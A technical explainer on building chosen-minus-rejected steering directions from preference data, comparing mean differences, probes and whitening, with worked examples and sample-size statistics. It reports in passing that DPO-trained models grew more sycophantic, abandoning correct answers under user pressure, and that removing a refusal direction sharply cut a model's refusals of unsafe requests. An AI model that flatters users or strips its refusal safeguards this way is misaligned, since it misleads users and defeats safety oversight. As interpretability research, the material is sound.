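# Chosen-minus-rejected directions: building them from preference data, finding out what they encode, and using them for steering and reward analysis

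## Preference data, activations and directions

A chosen-minus-rejected direction is a vector that researchers compute, without any training, from the internal activations of a language model. They start with a set of prompts, each paired with an answer that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. They run the model over both answers, subtract its activations on the rejected answer from its activations on the chosen one, and average these differences over the whole set. The resulting vector points roughly from the region where the model represents rejected answers to the region where it represents chosen ones. What the vector captures depends on the preference data and on how the model stores information.

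### Preference triples

A preference triple is a prompt with two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. For example, the prompt might ask how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The chosen answer gives three to four days and adds that the rice should go in soon after cooking. The rejected answer is "It'll be fine for weeks, don't worry." The chosen answer is more accurate, but it is also longer, more careful and less casual, and the label doesn't record which of these differences led to the choice.

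The label may come from a human annotator, an expert rater, another AI model or an automatic checker. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, the rejected answer may come from the model that wrote the chosen one, an earlier checkpoint, a deliberately adversarial generator or a human writer, and the choice of source determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. Much of the data is now synthetic. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that in most of the popular datasets a strong model rates the outputs of other models. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models released in 2025, the developers took the chosen answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion, so "chosen" in such data nearly means "written by the bigger model".

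*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats human labels as judgments rather than ground truth, because annotators follow instructions under time pressure, reasonable people disagree, and annotators can choose a confident wrong answer over a correct one.

### How models normally learn from preferences

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a reward model, a network that assigns a number r to an answer, and then train the language model to produce answers with a high r. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, connects the numbers to the labels:

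P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. If the chosen answer's reward is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance of winning, and if it is higher by 3, it has a 95% chance. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change these probabilities. The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, so we can't tell from preference pairs alone whether a good answer to one question deserves a higher reward than a good answer to another.

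Training the reward model minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the triples, which *From Approximation to Emergence* describes as logistic regression on reward differences. In the standard implementation that Lambert gives, a linear head computes r as w · h, where h is the last layer's activation at the answer's last token and w is a learned weight vector. The reward difference is then w · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)), so the head learns from the same kind of per-pair differences that a chosen-minus-rejected direction averages.

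Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the usual RLHF objective, which is to maximise the reward minus a penalty, weighted by a constant β, for drifting away from the starting model. That objective has a known best solution: the ideal model gives each answer its old probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for r gives β times the log of the new probability over the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

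L = −log σ( β log [π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer after the prompt, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. Before the first update, the two probabilities are equal, so the log-ratio is zero for both answers and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.5 and the loss has fallen to 0.47. β log(π/π₀) acts as an implicit reward, which anyone with both models can compute for any answer. The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, so, as Lambert points out, training can lower the probability of both answers, provided that the rejected one falls further.

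### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds one vector for each. At first, the vector encodes little more than which token it is. Each layer then computes updates from the vectors and adds them back. Its attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward block processes each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream, which *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) describes as the state that accumulates all the model's information about a token so far. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into scores for every possible next token.

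Each activation in the residual stream is identified by its layer and token position. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32 layers, so a 200-token answer yields 6,400 vectors. Getting one vector per answer means picking one or averaging. The last token is a common choice. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last position can use information from the entire text. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) gives this as the reason for collecting activations there.

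Each of these vectors is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has entries, typically thousands. A model represents a property as a direction if points further along some arrow in this space correspond to more of the property, and if roughly the same arrow works for many different texts. The dot product of an activation with the arrow then measures the property, and adding a positive multiple of the arrow to the activation increases it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the properties for which researchers have reported such directions. Representing a property as a single direction is an approximation, and for some properties a poor one. Braun compared 36 behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and concluded that steering is unreliable where a straight line is a poor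 fit to the model's representation of the behaviour.

### Four tools

**Difference of means.** For N triples, at a fixed layer and token position, the direction is

v = (1/N) Σ [h(chosen) − h(rejected)]

With paired data, averaging the differences gives the same vector v as subtracting the averages. Averaging tends to cancel differences that vary in direction from pair to pair and keep those that mostly point the same way, including unwanted ones. For example, if the chosen answers are usually longer, v can encode length as well as quality.

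A **linear probe** is a small classifier, σ(w · h + b), trained to predict a label from an activation h. Training chooses the vector w to separate the labels as well as possible, whereas the difference of means is just the vector from one class's average activation to the other's. High accuracy shows that a weighted sum can extract the information from the activation, but not that the model uses it. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) classes such evidence as correlational and calls for an intervention on the activations before any causal claim.

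**Steering by addition.** The intervention is usually the simplest one available. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces the activation h at a chosen layer by

h' = h + αv

where α is the steering coefficient. The weights stay as they were, and a negative α pushes the other way. The added vector is the same whatever h happens to be. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation, because the sum takes no account of how much of the behaviour the model already shows in that context, and the same α can therefore leave it in quite different places.

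A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that researchers train on a model's activations without labels. It converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each nonzero entry. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and too many nonzero entries. Each entry is called a sparse feature, and people try to name it by looking at the texts on which it is active. The meaning is obvious for some features but hard to describe for others.

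### Where contrastive directions came from

The idea of changing a language model's output through its activations predates the work on preferences. *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), a paper on a Python toolkit for steering, traces it to Plug and Play Language Models (Dathathri and colleagues, 2020), which adjusted activations using attribute classifiers. In 2022 Subramani and colleagues used gradient-based optimisation to find vectors that make a model produce a given sentence.

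Activation addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaced the optimisation with a subtraction. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* describes a method that needs only one pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The user runs the model on each, subtracts one set of activations from the other, multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result to the model's activations on a new prompt. With a vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank space, GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, brought up weddings in over 90% of its completions, against about 2% without the vector. Results were weaker for harder targets such as reducing toxicity. On a standard set of prompts that provoke toxic text, the "Love" minus "Hate" vector lowered a Llama 3 model's average toxicity score from 0.127 to 0.101, while a measure of disfluency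 rose from 16.0 to 20.4.

In October 2023, Zou and colleagues named the wider programme representation engineering and moved from one pair to sets of examples, typically between 5 and 128. Their templates asked the model to consider, for instance, the amount of honesty in a passage. They collected activations at the last token and took differences between pairs of examples. Instead of the mean, they mostly used the first principal component of those differences, the axis along which the differences are largest. Unlike a difference of means, a principal component has no inherent sign, so someone has to check which direction along it corresponds to more of the concept.

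Contrastive activation addition followed in December 2023 and uses the difference of means given above. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) even arranged their data as triples of a prompt, a positive completion and a negative one, but each completion was a single letter. In a typical example, the model was told that its developers would like it to use more slang and was asked whether it consented, with yes under A and no under B. The two versions of the prompt differed only in the last letter, and averaging hundreds of such differences was meant to isolate the behaviour.

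In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, adding the vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or change, raised the average probability of the answer matching that behaviour from 0.57 to 0.83 on 50 held-out questions. Subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours in this way, and adding a behaviour's vector raised the probability of the matching answer for all but sycophancy, where it fell from 0.63 to 0.60. Larger multipliers reduced the quality of open-ended text, and later users of the method have faced the same limit.

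All three methods produce attribute directions, meaning that the researcher chooses a behaviour, writes or collects examples that differ in it, and names the vector after it. Later work kept the subtraction but replaced the purpose-built examples with ordinary preference data. In 2024, Liu and colleagues and Cao and colleagues used the contrast between preferred and dispreferred answers, but both groups' methods included a training step. La Cava and Tagarelli's 2025 method, which they present as the first to use residual-stream directions for preference alignment, has no training step. They randomly sampled 100 triples from an existing preference dataset for mathematics and 100 from an existing one for programming, then computed a difference of means for each sample.

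Computing a chosen-minus-rejected direction takes almost the same arithmetic as computing an attribute direction, but the result is harder to interpret because nobody wrote the answers to differ in only one respect. The two answers about rice differ in at least four, and a real dataset also reflects the tastes of its annotators and the habits of the models that supplied the text. The direction's only label is "preferred", which is less specific than the name given to an attribute direction, though that name may not fit. Someone still has to find out what "preferred" meant in the dataset used.

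Researchers have used the direction in three ways. They add it to the residual stream to change a model's outputs, hoping to get some of the effect of preference training without changing the weights. They also use it to explain what alignment training did, by examining which properties of an answer the direction encodes and whether a trained model's activations have moved along it. Finally, they score answers by using the dot product of an answer's activations with the direction as a reward. Scoring again requires a choice of token position. The toolkit by Siddique and colleagues can average the dot product over all tokens, take it at the final token or keep the largest value, and these methods can rank the same two answers differently.

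## How the direction differs from an attribute probe

Chosen-minus-rejected directions differ from attribute directions mainly in their data. The examples in an attribute contrast differ, as far as possible, in only one property, while the answers in a preference triple may differ in many. Whether you average the differences or fit a classifier to them can change the resulting vector as much as the choice of data.

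### What an attribute contrast holds fixed

Some contrasts are very tight. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used the single-letter contrasts of contrastive activation addition to build a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In each of their 450 questions, a user gives a short biography and an opinion, and one of the two answer letters agrees with the user. The agreeing letter was A in exactly half of the questions, because otherwise the direction would have picked up the difference between the letters themselves. They also rebuilt the direction from 300 questions in another dataset with the same format. Its cosine similarity with the original was between 0.89 and 0.96 on every checkpoint. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

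Refusal is harder to isolate. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) took the difference between a model's average activations on 32 prompts that call for a refusal and on 32 harmless ones. Because the prompts aren't matched in pairs, this difference also reflects topic, such as burglary in one prompt and a soup recipe in another. They repeated the procedure for 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the 11 directions typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and several pairs were close to perpendicular, so even a named attribute may not be a single direction. Yet adding any of the 11 to the activations had much the same effect on how often the model refused, and mainly the style of refusal varied.

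Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between long-term and short-term outcomes in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. ("Preference" here means the model's own leaning towards sooner or later rewards, not an annotator's label.) They wrote 1,000 pairs of A/B prompts, half of them explicit about time and half implicit. In a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, a linear probe distinguished the two options with 99.2% accuracy at layer 26, but steering worked best at layers 19 to 22. The layer where a probe reads a property most accurately may therefore be the wrong place to change it. Another probe, for the reliability of a chain of reasoning, reached about 95% accuracy over layers 19 to 31, and its direction was perpendicular to the one for time, so activations at one layer can hold several attributes at once.

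### What the average over preference pairs contains

Suppose that the activation on an answer is a sum of attribute directions:

h = c + Σ a_k u_k + noise

Here c depends only on the prompt, u_k is the direction for attribute k, and a_k is the amount of that attribute in the answer. Both answers in a preference triple share the prompt, so c cancels in the per-pair difference d = h(chosen) − h(rejected):

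d = Σ Δa_k u_k + noise

Averaging over the triples removes whatever noise is unrelated to the label and gives the chosen-minus-rejected direction:

v = Σ E[Δa_k] u_k

E[Δa_k] is the average amount by which chosen answers exceed rejected ones in attribute k. The direction is a weighted mixture of all the attributes whose average difference isn't zero.

The weights become easier to interpret in a simplified case. Let attribute k differ in a fraction f of the pairs, always by the same size s, and let the answer with more of it win a fraction p of those pairs. Then

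E[Δa_k] = f · s · (2p − 1)

Only p reflects the annotators' preferences, while the other two factors describe the answers in the pairs. An attribute that annotators care about a great deal gets a small weight if the answers rarely differ in it. One that barely affects their choices can still dominate the direction if the answers differ in it often and by a lot. When p = 0.5, the attribute gets no weight, however large the differences are.

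All three quantities vary in practice. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared answers in three human preference datasets, Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. On average, the preferred answers validated the user somewhat more, but ties were common and the size of the gap varied by dataset. The largest gaps often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate, so a positive weight on validation doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators rewarded flattery. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports an average length gap of only about three words.

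Treating activations as a sum is an approximation that leaves out interactions between attributes. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) includes an interaction in its model of pairs of correct and incorrect responses to the same question. The model has terms for correctness, the language model's own judgement of each response, and the interaction between the two. The question's contribution cancels, as c does above, and a least-squares fit across the pairs estimates a separate vector for each remaining term. This requires a self-judgement label for every response and enough variety among the pairs. If the language model had judged every correct response right and every incorrect one wrong, no regression could separate correctness from self-judgement. The method can't be applied directly to ordinary preference data, because nobody has labelled the attributes.

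### A worked example with length and correctness

In a hypothetical set of 100 preference pairs, 80 have answers that differ only in length, by 3 units, and annotators chose the longer answer in 56 of them. The other 20 have answers that differ only in correctness, by 2 units, and annotators chose the correct answer in 18. The directions for length and correctness are perpendicular unit vectors in activation space.

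The annotators plainly care more about correctness, which won 90% of the time when it was at stake, against 70% for length. The mean difference comes out the other way round:

length: (56 × 3 − 24 × 3) / 100 = 0.96

correctness: (18 × 2 − 2 × 2) / 100 = 0.32

So v = (0.96, 0.32), which has a cosine of 0.95 with the length direction. Adding v to the residual stream would shift it three times as far along length as along correctness.

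We can now fit a linear reward head to the same differences, using the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section. The head is a weight vector w that gives the chosen answer a win probability of σ(w · d). Each pair here involves only one attribute, so the best weights reproduce the two observed win rates. For length, σ(3w) = 0.7 gives w = 0.28. For correctness, σ(2w) = 0.9 gives w = 1.10. The fitted vector (0.28, 1.10) has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the correctness direction and lies about 57 degrees from the mean difference.

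The gap between the two vectors can change which answer scores higher. For example, in a pair that doesn't occur in the data, one answer might be wrong but 3 units longer, and the other 2 units more correct. The mean difference scores the wrong answer higher, giving it 2.88 for its length and the correct one 0.64 for its correctness, whereas the fitted weights give them 0.85 and 2.20.

### The first gradient step, and what later steps correct

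The mean difference is also where the fit begins. For N pairs, the gradient of the reward head's loss L is

∇L(w) = −(1/N) Σ [1 − σ(w · d)] d

If a linear reward head starts at w = 0 and the activations stay frozen, σ(w · d) is ½ for every pair and the gradient is −v/2. One step of full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η therefore moves the weights to (η/2)v, which is proportional to the mean difference v. Training a standard reward model also updates the network underneath, which changes the per-pair differences as training proceeds.

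After the first step, the factor 1 − σ(w · d) is no longer the same for all pairs. It shrinks for pairs that the head ranks correctly with confidence and grows for those it ranks wrongly. With a learning rate of 1, the first step in the example gives weights of (0.48, 0.16) for length and correctness. The length weight is now well above its final value of 0.28, so the 24 pairs in which the shorter answer won together contribute more to its gradient than the 56 in which it lost. The second step changes the weights to (0.22, 0.29), so correctness now has the larger weight. Training stops when the opposing contributions balance. For length, 56 pairs each contribute 0.3 × 3 in one direction and 24 each contribute 0.7 × 3 in the other, so both sides total 50.4.

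Whitening gets most of the way there in one calculation. It multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of a covariance matrix and so scales down the directions in which the data vary a lot. For paired data the natural choice is the covariance of the per-pair differences, since the covariance of the raw activations also contains all the variation between prompts. In the example, the mean squared difference is 7.2 for length and 0.8 for correctness. Dividing each component of v by these numbers gives (0.13, 0.40), only 4 degrees from the logistic fit. (Using the covariance, which subtracts the mean first, changes the length of this vector but not its direction.)

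| Method | Weight on length | Weight on correctness | Cosine with length | Cosine with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Whitened mean difference | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Logistic fit | 0.28 | 1.10 | 0.25 | 0.97 |

When each pair differs in one attribute and the attribute directions are perpendicular, as here, the mean difference gives an attribute a weight of f · s · (2p − 1), whitening gives (2p − 1)/s, and the logistic fit gives log[p/(1 − p)]/s. Whitening and the logistic fit both remove the frequency f, so a rare attribute can count as much as a common one. They also divide by the size s, whereas the mean difference multiplies by it.

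Neither correction removes length from the result, because annotators chose the longer answer 70% of the time and a fit to their choices has to reflect that. Reweighting also can't separate two attributes that always differ together. If every correct answer in the dataset were also longer by the same amount, all three methods would return a blend of correctness and length.

The corrections also reduce precision. The logistic weight on correctness is estimated from 20 pairs. If annotators had chosen the correct answer in 17 or 19 of them instead of 18, the weight would have been 0.87 or 1.47, while the mean difference's correctness component would have moved only to 0.28 or 0.36. If they had chosen it in all 20, the logistic weight would have grown without limit.

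This problem is much worse with real activations. La Cava and Tagarelli used 100 triples per direction, and one of their models, Llama 3.1 8B, has 4,096 numbers in each activation. With so few pairs in so many dimensions, some weight vector will almost certainly rank every training pair correctly, even if the labels are random. The covariance matrix also has no inverse. Both methods then need regularisation, a penalty or constraint that keeps the weights small. The strength of the regularisation affects the resulting direction, whereas the mean difference has no such setting.

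### Reading a property and moving along it

The worked example used perpendicular attributes. When attributes aren't perpendicular, the mean difference and the fitted probe differ for another reason, which *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains for probes of factual truth. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that isn't perpendicular to it. If the unrelated feature varies between statements, it interferes with readings along the truth direction. Logistic regression reduces this interference by tilting its weight vector away from the truth direction. The tilt makes the probe more accurate on similar data but a worse estimate of the truth direction.

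Steering with the tilted vector can change the unrelated feature that the probe was designed to exclude. Suppose truth lies along (1, 0) and the other feature along (0.6, 0.8). A probe unaffected by the other feature must be perpendicular to it, so it points along (0.8, −0.6), 37 degrees from truth. This vector equals 1.25 times the truth direction minus 0.75 times the other direction, so adding it to an activation raises truth and lowers the other feature.

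Marks and Tegmark instead use the difference of means, which leaves the tilt out. They add the tilt back only when classifying new data of the same kind, by multiplying by the inverse covariance. They note that this amounts to linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier from 1936. In their tests on Llama 2 models, the difference of means classified statements about as accurately as logistic regression, and its directions had more influence on the models' output.

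Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call the mean difference a pattern and the fitted probe a filter, terms they take from neuroimaging. The pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, and the filter is the direction from which a linear readout best predicts the concept. The paper also relates the two by how much weight each gives to the variance of the activations along the direction. The filter gives it none and maximises only the squared correlation with the label, while the pattern maximises that squared correlation times the variance. As the weight on variance increases further, the direction approaches the first principal component, which does not depend on the label.

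They tested the scale on an image classifier trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using photographs in which every landbird stood on land and every waterbird on water. Training penalised the classifier for relying on a background direction, and they varied how they estimated that direction. With the pure filter, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was only about 61% to 63%. Accuracy rose quickly as they gave variance more weight, then levelled off over a range that includes the mean difference. This supports the mean difference as an estimator, but the experiment covered a single, controlled attribute in images and did not involve preference labels.

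The same caution applies to a result that La Cava and Tagarelli cite in favour of the mean difference. Belrose (2023) proved that no other linear method has a lower worst-case error in recovering the direction of a linearly encoded concept. With attribute data that concept is the attribute, but with preference data it is "chosen in this dataset", so recovering it accurately means recovering the mixture, including length. Fel and colleagues' derivation also assumes that the concept varies independently of everything else in the activations, as it does in a balanced contrast set, but preference pairs are not balanced in this way.

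### What each tool is good for

An attribute probe is trained to detect a named attribute, and tests can show that it detects something else. Marks and Tegmark used statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", whose truth correlated strongly (0.85) with the probability the largest Llama 2 model assigned to them. A probe trained on these statements could therefore have detected probability instead of truth, so they added negated statements, for which the correlation was −0.63, and a set of nonfactual texts with likely or unlikely endings. They also compared statements that one number is larger than another with statements that it is smaller. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two sets, whereas in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated along a common direction. Testing a probe trained on one set against the other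 would therefore reveal its failure in the smaller model.

The chosen-minus-rejected direction has no equivalent check. Testing it on held-out triples from the same dataset shows whether it predicts the annotators' choices, but it could pass that test by tracking length. A test on other data is informative, but a failure might only mean that the other annotators had different tastes or that the answers differed in other ways.

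Attribute probes, by contrast, require a list of attributes. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wanted to steer models towards different human values, so they first had to decide which values to include. They chose 31 from psychology, cross-cultural research, moral philosophy and AI safety, including four from outside the usual Western frameworks (face, karma, honour and spirituality). Each value then needed its own contrast data. More values can be added, but the method provides no direction for a value that isn't on the list.

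Preference data can contain traits that nobody would have thought to list. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. There was no obvious cause in the preference data. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and an AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. The trait came from the models that had written the answers. In half of the data, the chosen answers came from the large Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from the small one, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic. Training on that half gave a rate of 35%, and training on it with the labels swapped gave 0.6%. Removing the 60,000 pairs whose differences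 pointed most strongly towards the behaviour didn't reduce it.

In terms of the mixture, this looks like an attribute with a very small s and an f close to 1. Averaging over many pairs would keep such a difference because it has the same sign in nearly all of them. An attribute probe would have missed it unless someone had already suspected sycophancy. This is an inference, because Blank and colleagues trained models on the pairs but did not test whether the averaged direction carries the trait.

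What a "sycophancy" direction measures depends on the examples used to build it, just as it does for a "preferred" direction. Yang and colleagues also tested Olmo 3 7B before and after DPO on three sycophancy benchmarks and found increases of only 2 to 4 percentage points. One of those benchmarks also counts correct answers that the model abandons under pushback, but it uses different questions and rebuttals.

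Reward modelling also separates overall preference from named attributes. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes a model with one head for the chosen-or-rejected label and others for named attributes, all reading the same features. It treats the label as a proxy for overall quality, but the label can be a poor proxy for a particular attribute. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025), a single head trained on preferences scored 0.506 on user-friendliness, about chance. That paper applies principal component analysis to the differences between preferred and rejected answers and uses the components as separate reward heads. Different heads did best on different attributes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents this as an extension of the linear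 Bradley-Terry model that replaces its single vector with a set of perpendicular ones. Researchers using this method don't have to list the attributes in advance, but they do have to work out afterwards what each component means.

The two kinds of direction can also be used together. Yang and colleagues projected chosen and rejected answers onto their sycophancy direction and averaged the difference in scores over the pairs. This average is the dot product of the chosen-minus-rejected direction with the sycophancy direction, and it was positive in all three model families they studied. It equals sycophancy's own weight in the chosen-minus-rejected direction only if the other attributes mixed into that direction are perpendicular to sycophancy; otherwise, they contribute to the average too.

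### When the two coincide

A chosen-minus-rejected direction is an attribute direction if the average difference is zero for every attribute but one. Yang and colleagues' contrast set would meet this condition if treated as preference data from an annotator who always prefers the answer that agrees with the user. The answers can differ in other ways, as long as those differences cancel on average. In the worked example, discarding 32 of the 56 pairs in which the longer answer won would leave 24 wins each for longer and shorter answers. Length would still differ in 48 of the remaining 68 pairs, but the mean difference would be (0, 0.47), which has only a correctness component. Balancing the data this way requires measuring the attribute to be cancelled, so it can't remove one that nobody has noticed.

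Whether to average or fit is a separate choice. Whitening leaves the direction of the mean difference unchanged if the data vary equally in all directions, or if the mean difference lies along a principal axis of the variation. In either case, logistic regression usually gives a similar direction, though not always the same one. Suppose the 100 pairs had been split evenly, with 50 differing by one unit in length and 50 by one unit in correctness, and the win rates were still 70% and 90%. The mean difference would be (0.20, 0.40) and the logistic fit (0.85, 2.20), between 5 and 6 degrees apart instead of 57.

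## Choosing the pairs, token positions and layers

Anyone who builds a chosen-minus-rejected direction has to decide which pairs to use, what text to put around each answer, which token and layer to read, and how to scale the final vector. They should first check whether the per-pair differences point roughly the same way, because any set of vectors has an average, even if it resembles none of them.

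### Do the differences agree?

Scale each per-pair difference to length 1, take the cosine similarity between every two of them, and call the average c. There's a shortcut for large sets. If m is the average of the N unit-length differences, then

c = (N|m|² − 1) / (N − 1)

With 100 pairs and an average vector of length 0.244, c is 0.05. This is small, but it is more agreement than chance would produce. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, and the average of thousands of such cosines would be much closer to zero.

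The value of c determines how many pairs the builder needs. Suppose the pairs are independent draws from some large population, whose true mean difference is μ. The expected dot product of two different draws is |μ|², so |μ|² = c. The average of N draws has an expected squared length of c + (1 − c)/N, because each difference has a dot product of 1 with itself and c, on average, with the others. Its expected dot product with μ is c. Dividing by the two lengths gives, approximately,

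cos(estimate, true mean) = √[ Nc / (1 + (N − 1)c) ]

For c = 0.05 and 20 pairs, this is √(1/1.95), or 0.72. The table gives the expected cosine for other cases.

| Average pairwise cosine c | 20 pairs | 100 pairs | 1,000 pairs | Pairs needed for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.95 | about 920 |
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.99 | about 180 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 | about 30 |

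The true mean is unknown in practice, but you can split the pairs at random into two halves and compute the cosine between their averages. Its expected value is roughly the square of the value in the table, or about 0.84 for c = 0.05 and 100 pairs in each half. A much lower cosine means that another sample from the same dataset would give a noticeably different direction. Bias in the dataset can go undetected even when the cosine is high, because both halves share it.

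Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that vectors from 5 to 30 pairs varied too much to reveal differences between prompt formats, while vectors from 200 to 500 pairs had cosines above 0.99 with one another. In a longer version of the study, Braun compared vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures are slightly inflated because the 500 pairs included the smaller sample. The overlap alone would give a cosine of about 0.45 at 100 pairs, even if the differences had nothing in common. Comparing vectors built from separate halves of the data avoids this problem.

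### How well agreement predicts steering

Braun also tested whether agreement predicts steering success, using 36 datasets of 1,000 two-option questions. Each dataset covers one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Braun built each vector by contrastive activation addition from 250 questions, using layer 13 activations from Llama 2 7B Chat. The model read each question twice, once with the answer that matches the behaviour appended and once with the other answer. Braun then added the vector with a coefficient of 1 and measured, on 500 other questions, how much the model's score for the matching answer rose relative to its score for the other answer.

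The average effect was positive, but steering moved the answers the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets. Two geometric measures predicted which datasets steering would work well on. One is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. The other, d′, is the distance between the two groups' average activations divided by the spread of the activations along the line joining them. Both had statistically significant rank correlations with the effect size, the share of questions that moved the wrong way and an overall ranking of steerability.

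With 36 datasets, a rank correlation of only about 0.33 is significant at the 5% level, so a correlation can be significant while still being fairly weak. There were also clear exceptions. On a measure of how quickly the vector settles as pairs are added, the dataset ranked 32nd for steerability scored 0.90, the same as the top dataset, while the one ranked 34th scored 0.19.

The relationship with effect size may also be partly mechanical, because differences that disagree cancel and leave a shorter average. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If the differences within a dataset all had the same length, these ratios would correspond to c of about 0.25 and below 0.06. With the coefficient fixed at 1, datasets with poor agreement received weaker steering, which would reduce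 the effect even if the direction were just as good. The share of questions that moved the wrong way is better evidence because it depends less on steering strength.

High agreement can also come from something irrelevant. Braun tried seven prompt formats, some of which told the model to show the behaviour in one copy and avoid it in the other. With instructions and no appended answer, vectors from only 10 pairs had cosines above 0.95 with the full vector for most datasets, but steering was no more reliable. All the tests used the format with an appended answer and no instructions, which may have put the other formats at a disadvantage. The cosines were probably high because each difference contained the effect of the same two instructions. In preference data, a formatting habit or a consistent difference between the models that wrote the answers could also raise agreement. High agreement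 therefore shows only that the pairs have something in common, though low agreement is still a reason to inspect the data.

These results come from one model and from single-token answers. Ordinary preference answers differ in many more ways, so c will probably be lower and the average noisier.

### Why a good average can fit single prompts badly

Adding pairs brings the estimate closer to the true mean but doesn't change how far the individual differences are from it. On average, the cosine between a unit-length difference and the true mean is √c. For c = 0.05, that is 0.22, or an angle of about 77 degrees, while the estimate from 1,000 pairs has a cosine of 0.99 with the true mean.

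Whether this matters depends on how the differences vary across pairs. If every difference has a cosine of 0.2 with a shared direction u and the rest is unrelated from pair to pair, then c is 0.04, and every chosen response lies further along u than its rejected one. If instead 60% of the differences point exactly along u and 40% point exactly the other way, the average has length 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so c is again 0.04. With 1,000 such pairs, the average would almost certainly point along u, but adding it would be wrong for 40% of the prompts.

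Something similar could happen if annotators preferred short answers for factual questions and long ones for requests for advice. One can detect this by computing the cosine between each difference and the average of the others, then looking at the whole distribution, especially the share below zero. If that share is large, it may help to split the pairs by prompt type. Each group may have its own consistent direction, in which case a single vector for the whole dataset is unsuitable.

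### Which pairs to use

The pairs can come from one domain or several. La Cava and Tagarelli built separate directions for mathematics and programming. Pooling domains gives broader coverage but may lower agreement, and the refusal experiments of Joad and colleagues suggest that the better choice depends on whether the direction will be added or removed. Adding any of their 11 directions made models refuse more, so a single category was enough for that purpose. Removing a direction, by subtracting each activation's component along it, was more selective. When they removed the direction for unsafe requests, refusals of such requests fell sharply, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the time in categories such as incomplete or unsupported requests. Removing a direction built from all 11 categories reduced refusals in every category.

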